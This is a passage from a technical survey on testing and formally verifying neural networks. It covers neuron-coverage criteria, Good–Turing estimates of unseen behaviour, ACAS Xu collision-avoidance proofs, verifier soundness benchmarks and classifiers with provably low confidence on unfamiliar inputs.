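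The tool found thousands of errors like this, but it would have found many of them by searching for disagreement alone. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on handwritten digits with and without the coverage goal. In all three comparisons, the coverage goal made the generated images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first comparison. They considered this a good tradeoff because many disagreements can have the same cause.

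The largest early test of the idea was unfavourable. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) used two standard attacks, which search for small changes to an image that make a network give a wrong output. They added a term to each attack that rewards spreading activity across the units of a layer. By varying the weight on this term, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They correlated coverage with three qualities of a suite for each network, each attack and each of four thresholds, giving 64 correlations per quality. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

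| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look, by automatic scores | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Answers became less evenly spread across classes because searching for higher coverage pushes images towards the classes that activate more units. The results also varied between attacks. For one digit network, the correlation between coverage and successful attacks was 0.76 with the first attack and −0.16 with the second.

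As the weight on spreading activity rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Part of this drop follows from the experiment's design, because a search with two goals will usually do worse on each than a search for that goal alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coverage is a poor target for generating tests, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary test set with high coverage is better than one with low coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless.

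Most other work from those years reached similar conclusions. In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that structural coverage criteria could mislead when applied to neural networks. Yan and colleagues found that coverage-driven search exposed fewer defects and did less to make networks robust than gradient search, which changes an input in whatever direction most increases the network's error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison and reached the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues were more positive in 2020, finding that structural coverage and measures of how far an input lies from the training data complement each other.

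### Measuring the spread of a whole layer

One response to the criticism was to stop counting units one by one. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that units are not like statements in a program, because an "inactive" unit can still affect the result and the units in a layer work together. Their criterion, Neural Coverage, uses the covariance of each pair of units, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. For a layer with m units, the coverage is

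(1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of units i and j

and the network's coverage is the total over its layers. There is no threshold to choose.

To test Neural Coverage, Yuan and colleagues used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They took 100 of the 17,500 reviews in the test set and shuffled the words to produce 17,500 dummy reviews, then produced 175,000 in the same way. They reasoned that a good criterion should give the real reviews the highest value. Neural Coverage was 1,280 for the real reviews, 133 for the larger dummy set and 11 for the smaller one. Most of the older criteria gave the 175,000 dummy reviews a higher value than the real ones. For example, range coverage with 100 sections rose by 5.3% for these dummy reviews and by 1.9% for the real reviews.

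In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that Neural Coverage is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the value reaches 100 and stays there. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell from a value of 1,280 how much remains to be done.

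Kim and colleagues also dispute the ranking that Yuan and colleagues used as the right answer. Slightly altered copies of a few inputs may look repetitive to a person but still activate the network in varied ways. A test set that reveals more faults also need not have higher coverage. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug covers less code than a full suite that triggers none.

### Language models

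Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They made small changes to the spelling or wording of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some changes left the model's answer the same and others made it wrong. In one example, the task was to tell whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

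Altered texts raised coverage whether or not the model misclassified them, and the misclassified ones raised it by only 0.32% more on average. For the type of model that now powers chatbots, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the misclassified texts and by 21.6 with the others. Unusual spelling was enough to push units outside their normal ranges.

The criteria were better at describing the make-up of a test set. They ranked sets correctly by variety in 44 of 56 comparisons and by balance between classes in 30 of 33. They also helped somewhat in finding errors. Random changes to the texts fooled the models in 15.89% of 10,000 attempts. Keeping the variants that raised ordinary neuron coverage, and altering those further, increased this only to 16.04%. Combining three criteria increased it to 20.45%, a useful gain for a few minutes of extra computing.

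Newer proposals measure coverage of features closer to meaning than single units. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, point out that any change of topic activates different units, so a tester can raise neuron coverage with prompts that have nothing to do with safety. Their method runs a small set of harmful prompts through the model, finds the main directions in which its internal activity varies across them, and measures how well a test set covers those directions. In their experiments, coverage rose with effective jailbreak prompts but rose little with duplicates or harmless ones. However, if the first set of prompts omits a kind of harm, the measure may have no direction for it, much as a program has no branch for a case the programmer forgot.

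*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Testers don't have to choose harms in advance, but the list contains only features the autoencoder has learned to separate.

None of these experiments tested a reward model. Neuron coverage could easily be counted in one, because reward models are usually transformers too. Repeating the experiments on errors would be harder, because someone would first have to decide which scores were wrong, and reward models lack the specification needed to decide that.

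### Estimating how much behaviour is still unseen

Neuron coverage is the percentage of a network's units that tests have activated, not the probability that the next input will activate a new one. At 99% coverage, that probability could be one in ten or one in a million. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Testers draw n inputs independently from the test distribution and record a pattern for each, such as which units in a certain layer are active. The number of patterns that appear exactly once, divided by n, estimates the chance that the next input will produce a new pattern. If 40 patterns appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

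The estimate works because any test can be treated as the "next" input. If we set one test aside, its pattern is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 40 tests whose pattern appeared once. In general, a pattern with probability p appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the pattern is absent from the first n − 1 tests and appears in the next. Adding this up over all patterns gives the probability that the test after the first n − 1 shows a new pattern. This method doesn't require knowing how many patterns exist.

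How useful the estimate is depends on what counts as a pattern. If a pattern is the full combination of active units in a large network, nearly every input produces a different one, so the estimate stays close to 100% however long testing continues. Counting single units or features is coarser. One input activates many of them, so the same calculation estimates the average number of new units or features that the next input will activate. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that on the order of 10,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features in several autoencoders for a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features are rare and others may never activate.

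The network may handle an input with a new activation pattern correctly, and it may fail on an input whose pattern is familiar. The 3/n rule remains the relevant bound on the failure rate.

Like that rule, Good–Turing estimation needs independent draws, so it does not apply to tests produced by a coverage-guided search. Its estimate also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. Testers could extend it to a new distribution if they had a limit on the density ratio, but nobody has such a limit for a policy in training. If no input were more than 10 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the chance of a new pattern would be at most 10 times as high, or about 4% in the example.

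## ACAS Xu: proving a property of a neural network over a whole region of inputs

Neural network verification proves a property for every input in a stated region, so it needs no test distribution or density ratio. Researchers developed many of its methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype of the system used small neural networks whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Engineers could therefore state precisely what the networks should do, and they proved several of these statements. Later work showed that aircraft following the networks' advice could still collide, and that some verification programs had certified false properties.

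### Two properties of the networks

ACAS Xu gives the aircraft one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the answers in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table is more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB.

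Each network handles one of five previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has 300 units in six layers and outputs a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

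Most learned models have no specification, but here the table supplies one for the situations it lists, and basic knowledge of flying supplies more. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Each consists of a box of inputs, meaning a range for each of the five numbers, and a required output. These are two of them:

| | Intruder ahead and approaching | Intruder near, approaching from the left |
|---|---|---|
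| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 250 to 400 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead | 0.2 to 0.4 radians (11° to 23°) to the left |
| Intruder's heading | within 0.042 radians of the opposite direction, on one side | within 0.005 radians of the opposite direction, on one side |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | 100 to 400 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | 0 to 400 feet per second |
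| Required output | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "strong right" has the lowest score |

The first box contains infinitely many inputs but makes up about one 40-millionth of the networks' operating range by volume. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The same number of inputs drawn uniformly at random from the operating range would have had less than a 4% chance of including any from this box.

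### Bounds and splitting

The networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive ("on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Both rules are linear, so if we fix the state of every unit, the whole network becomes one linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, can find the formula's smallest value. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90.

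Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every network would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) gives 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining such formulas produces a network that can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution.

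Practical methods avoid most of the combinations by computing bounds. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The claim to prove is that y is never negative.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, passes ranges of values through the network. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1. The smallest first output minus the largest second output is 0 − 1, so y is at least −1. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines two outputs that cannot occur together. The first unit outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 1 only if x1 is 1.

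Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, the first unit always outputs exactly x1 + x2. The second unit may be on or off. Its graph is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to 1, and a straight line from one end of the graph to the other never falls below it. The second output is therefore at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which gives

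y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y is at least −1/2. This bound is tighter than −1, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

The remaining error comes from not knowing whether the second unit is on, so we treat the two cases separately. If x1 ≥ x2, the unit outputs x1 − x2 and y = 2·x2. If x1 < x2, it outputs 0 and y = x1 + x2. Neither formula can be negative when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the two cases cover the whole square, so y is at least 0 throughout the square. The proof needed only two of the four on-off combinations because the bounds had already shown that the first unit can be treated as on throughout.

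Branch and bound applies the same steps to a large network:

1. Compute a lower bound on the output over the region. If it proves the property, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If the search finds one, return SAT and stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a unit that could be on or off, split the region into those two cases, and return to step 1 for each.

If every region is ruled out, the answer is UNSAT. The procedure must end because there are finitely many units, and linear programming gives an exact answer once all their states are fixed. But it may take far too long. Some tools split the input ranges instead, which works well when there are few inputs. In the example, however, input splitting with interval bounds would never finish. Squares with sides of 0.001, for instance, prove only that y is at least −0.001.

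### The first proofs

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases, active and inactive, only after five repairs have not fixed its violation. After about 10% of the units had been split, the tightened bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

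Reluplex greatly outperformed general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, each with a four-hour limit. It solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Of the four logic solvers tested, two solved two queries each and the other two solved none.

The ten properties were much harder. They required 171 queries, because some properties applied to many networks. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. It proved the first property in the table for 42 networks in a total of 7.8 hours, and the second, which concerns only one network, in 5.4 hours. A property about distant intruders took 50 hours for a single network. One of the five timeouts was for a property whose box covered the network's whole operating range.

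Most of the counterexamples exposed a fault in the specification. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was a real error, an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this error, and the team planned to retrain the network.

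### The annual competition

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers that began in 2020, still uses the ACAS Xu networks. The original queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 queries.

In the 2025 competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, the best tool on each of the 16 main benchmarks received 100 points and the others received a proportional share. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It settled 2,575 queries, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The organisers observe that the best tools are converging on one design, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors and uses them in branch and bound.

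Four of the seven tools gave no wrong answers under the strictest check. CORA gave 2, NeuralSAT 5 and SobolBox 55, counting SAT answers without a valid counterexample as wrong. Unlike the others, SobolBox samples inputs and answers UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer describes those UNSAT answers as unsound.

In 2026 the number of competing tools grew to 13. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Stony Brook University's Vibecheck, then PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

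The largest benchmark network is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some VGG16 queries allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of two transformer image classifiers, and language reward models are usually transformers too. These classifiers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The smallest reward model that Wu and colleagues tested is about 40,000 times larger.

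### Correct decisions that end in a collision

The ten properties concern one decision at a time. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next input to the networks. The safety of this closed loop depends on the whole sequence of decisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the loop was safe. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately while flying at constant speed, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, since a collision under them cannot be caused by a bad sensor or a slow response.

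The program works backwards from collisions, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. It divides these states into 1,267,200 small regions. For each region, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads there. It then repeats this for the earlier states. If no earlier states remain, the collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

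This is model checking in reverse, and it needs a finite number of states, so Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to a network. The program only has to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or type that have few enough inputs for a grid.

The search found collisions within a minute. The collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one encounter, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving clear of its path when the networks turn it back into danger. A property that forbids "clear of conflict" would not rule out either collision, because it does not require a turn to be early enough or in the right direction.

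A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle to it, which is an input to the network, jumps from −180° to 180° even though the physical situation hardly changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

They then tried narrower conditions. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. For speeds of 950 to 1,000, it found a collision in the original system. The proof checks for collisions only once per second, and it does not apply to the networks without rounding, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

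Random simulation was a poor substitute for this search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain no collision. In those 150 million encounters, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

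These results are for an early prototype and don't show that ACAS Xu makes flying more dangerous overall. Engineers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision, as in the encounter with the intruder behind.

Other researchers have also built tools for closed loops. An earlier analysis of a simpler system with smaller networks took 227 hours of processor time, even though it considered only one speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran's program checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, again with rounding. Researchers compare closed-loop tools every year, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 benchmarks.

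A reward model and the policy it trains also form a loop. For aircraft, a few equations of motion describe the part of the loop outside the network. For a reward model, that part is the training of another large network, which is far harder to describe in a form a verifier could use.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but the deployed network rounds them, and the results depend on the hardware and the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Such differences matter when a property holds by a very small margin.

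The verifier's calculations also contain rounding errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Jia and Rinard that exploited rounding errors in networks that had passed verification.

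In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. They therefore scored the tools a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth. In the second scoring, wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN stayed at 0.

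The proofs may be correct despite the higher counts. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that results in borderline cases still depend on their reference software and machine.

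### Testing verifiers on known answers

Verifiers are complicated programs and also contain ordinary bugs. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer is harder to check, and if no other tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

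Zhou and colleagues addressed this by training networks with planted errors. They choose a point close to a labelled input and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network to resist the usual attacks nearby, so that a quick search will not find the planted point. They mix these cases with ordinary ones so that developers cannot assume every property is false. Their 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, and any verifier that certifies one of the affected properties must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The competition has since added a version of the benchmark.

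Troxell and colleagues instead built networks for which the property is true by design. One construction begins with layers that map every input in the region to the same point. For any x between a and b, t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) equals t, because both ReLUs output 0. The later layers receive the same values for every input in the region, so the label cannot change there, however large those layers are.

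They ran five verifiers on 225 such cases with a limit of ten minutes each. UNSAT was the correct answer every time:

| Verifier | UNSAT | SAT | No answer | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

For 22 of the cases, the correct answer was determined by a numerical search for violations rather than a proof, but none of the eight false SAT answers came from these cases. False SAT answers are false alarms, which are less dangerous than false proofs, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when the region extended to 99.9% of the distance at which the network would fail.

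The paper also reports a false proof, found in a separate set of cases where the property was untrue. To show that an image keeps its label, a verifier must rule out every other label. One step of a popular tool checked the other labels in turn but kept only the result for the last one. If an earlier label could win and the last could not, the tool wrongly reported UNSAT. The developers have fixed the bug, and the paper does not name the tool.

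Many of the unanswered cases come from the same weakness that interval bounds showed in the two-unit example. The networks in one group add up terms of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where b is larger than c. Such a term is never negative, because the first unit always receives the larger number. A verifier that bounds the two units separately doesn't account for this relationship. The best tools proved only 36 of the 46 cases in this group.

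### Sound arithmetic and checkable proofs

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. This makes the ranges slightly wider, which may prevent a proof when the margin is tiny. PyRAT's developers say that the tool remains sound under rounding.

Another remedy is to prove the property for a whole family of similar networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the tool NNV that lets the weights vary within stated limits. This covers the rounding that occurs when engineers store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. In one test, the researchers let the weights of one layer of a digit classifier vary by 0.2% of their range, roughly the effect of storing them in 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the label would not change for 69 of 100 images, compared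 with 13 for an earlier method. NNV3 does not yet model the rounding in the network's calculations when the network runs in integer arithmetic. For networks too large for this analysis, NNV3 can sample inputs and give a probabilistic guarantee, but the result then depends on the input distribution again.

Bak and Tran's grid avoids the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic in another way, because their program runs the real network on every grid point the network can receive. This works for ACAS Xu because it has few inputs, but a network with 30 inputs would need 10^30 runs even with only ten grid values per input.

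A verifier can guard against its own bugs by writing out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The proof for the two-unit network would list its two cases and give a reason for each. In the case x1 ≥ x2, y equals 2·x2, so a negative y would require a negative x2, which the input range rules out. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic is right, and it can use exact fractions. If a bug in the search produced a faulty proof, the checker would reject it.

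Several groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that an early version was tied to one verifier and could not check the others. The competition so far requires evidence only for SAT answers, though Kaulen and colleagues name a proof for every UNSAT answer as a long-term goal.

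## Image classifiers far from their training data

Each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network has a known range, so a proof can cover the whole operating region. A small photograph has thousands of pixel values, and most combinations of them look like nothing anyone has labelled. Such inputs have no correct label to require, but engineers can still require the classifier to report low confidence on them. Standard networks provably violate this requirement far from their training data, and researchers have built others that provably meet it.

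### Why confidence rises with distance

A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, softmax gives the same result as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered what happens when somebody multiplies every input value by a growing factor t. The input then moves along a ray, a straight line outwards from the origin. They proved that along almost any ray, the confidence of a ReLU classifier tends to 100%. The proof has four steps:

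1. The network's units have finitely many on-off combinations, each with its own linear formula for the class scores. The inputs that produce a given combination form a convex region with flat sides.
2. A ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it, because the region would have to contain the whole stretch in between.
3. The ray therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one last region forever.
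4. In that region each class score has the form at + b. The class with the largest a pulls ahead by an amount that grows in proportion to t, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

For example, suppose the scores of two classes in the last region are 2t + 1 and t + 3. The first score minus the second is t − 2, so the first class has probability σ(t − 2). This rises from 27% at t = 1 to 99.97% at t = 10, without any added evidence for the first class.

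The theorem holds only if the slopes differ. With scores of 2t + 1 and 2t + 3, the second class would keep a probability of 88% however large t became. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine equal slopes in a normally trained network. They also note that dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not help, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit.

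Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the factor by which they had to multiply images of random noise before the network reported 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

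Training can reduce the problem within the valid range. One method searches around noise images for the most confident errors and trains the network to report low confidence there. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on noise images altered by such a search from 100% to 11%, with no loss of accuracy. But the theorem still applied because the network was still a ReLU network, and the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose only from 8.1 to 45.3.

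*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several kinds of classifier and reports that fully connected ReLU networks still gave extreme probabilities on data from outside the training distribution, regardless of how many training examples they had. Two Bayesian methods gave probabilities around 50%.

A ReLU network with a single output, such as a simple reward model, also becomes linear far enough along each ray, so its score rises or falls without limit unless the slope is zero. The theorem does not carry over directly to language reward models because their input is text, which cannot be scaled up.

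### Building in low confidence

Some older networks have low confidence far from their training data. A radial basis function network adds up functions that each peak at a training example and fall towards zero with distance from it. Far from all the examples, every function is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave ReLU classifiers the same property. They added two density models, which estimate how likely an image is. One describes the familiar images of the task, and the other describes a large collection of unrelated images. The combined probability of a class is

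P(class) = (r × c + 1/K) / (r + 1)

where c is the network's own probability for the class and r is the familiar density divided by the unfamiliar one. When r is large, the network's answer passes through almost unchanged. When r is close to 0, every class gets about 1/K, whatever the network's answer.

Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves, and the method forces every unfamiliar curve to be wider than every familiar one. Narrow curves fall off faster, so r shrinks towards 0 with distance. An example has ten classes and a single numerical input, with one familiar curve of standard deviation 1 and one unfamiliar curve of standard deviation 10, both centred on 0. Even if the network's own probability is 100%, the formula limits the confidence to 92% at an input of 0, 62% at 2 and 10.3% at 4, compared with 10% for a pure guess.

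The same formula can give an upper limit for every image within distance R of a given image. To get this limit, one computes r as if the given image were R closer to every familiar centre and R farther from every unfamiliar centre.

Meinke and Hein took 200 images of pure noise for each of five datasets and found the largest ball around each image in which they could guarantee that their own classifier's confidence was at most 1.1 times that of a pure guess. They then searched the same balls for images on which other classifiers were more confident than on a typical real image. For every noise image on every dataset, the search succeeded against both an ordinary network and one that had learned to report low confidence on unrelated photographs. The guarantee raised the error rate slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

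However, noise is easy to tell from photographs. Bell curves describe images too crudely to give useful limits around an unfamiliar photograph that resembles familiar ones.

### Guarantees around unfamiliar photographs

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks to have provably low confidence on such photographs. For each unfamiliar training image, they used interval bounds to compute an upper limit on the network's confidence anywhere in a small ball around the image, and trained the network to lower that limit. For CIFAR-10, the ball allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. For example, they proved that the confidence stays below 22.7% everywhere in the ball around a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of the ten classes.

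A classifier that gave every class 10% on every image would also satisfy this requirement, so the researchers checked that familiar images still got higher confidence. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC replaces the confidence on each unfamiliar image with the proved upper limit for the ball around that image. An ordinary network has no useful upper limit, so its guaranteed AUC is 0.

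The method worked best on photographs of house numbers. The guaranteed AUC was at least 97.3% against three sets of other photographs, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. A digit classifier trained this way had an average confidence of 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, although it was trained on no dataset of letters. An ordinary network's average confidence on the letters was 91.5%. But the guaranteed AUC for letters was only 3.3%, because the digit experiments allowed each pixel value to change by 0.3, enough to alter an image considerably.

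On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed network and an ordinary one of similar design both scored 90.1%. Deeper networks were already more accurate, but the researchers were restricted to fairly shallow ones because interval bounds become looser with every layer.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed most of this cost by dividing the work between two networks. A small network with five main layers estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, and only this network needs a proof. A classifier of any size supplies the class probabilities c, and the system reports

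P(class) = q × c + (1 − q) / K

Since c is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × q. If the researchers prove that q stays below 5% throughout a ball, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 14.5% there, whatever the large classifier outputs.

The small network also stops confidence from growing along rays. The researchers forced all the weights in its last layer to be negative. The ReLU units that feed this layer never output negative values, so if their outputs grow with distance, the final score falls without limit and q tends to 0. The outputs grew with distance in every case the researchers checked.

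This table compares the methods, with the 2020 method retrained on the same unfamiliar images as the 2021 one:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ordinary | 95.01% | 93.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2020 method | 87.39% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2021 method | 94.99% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
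| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Ordinary | 77.38% | 81.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 2021 method | 77.16% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Larger photographs of animals | Flowers | Ordinary | 96.34% | 92.3% | 0% |
| Larger photographs of animals | Flowers | 2021 method | 97.25% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

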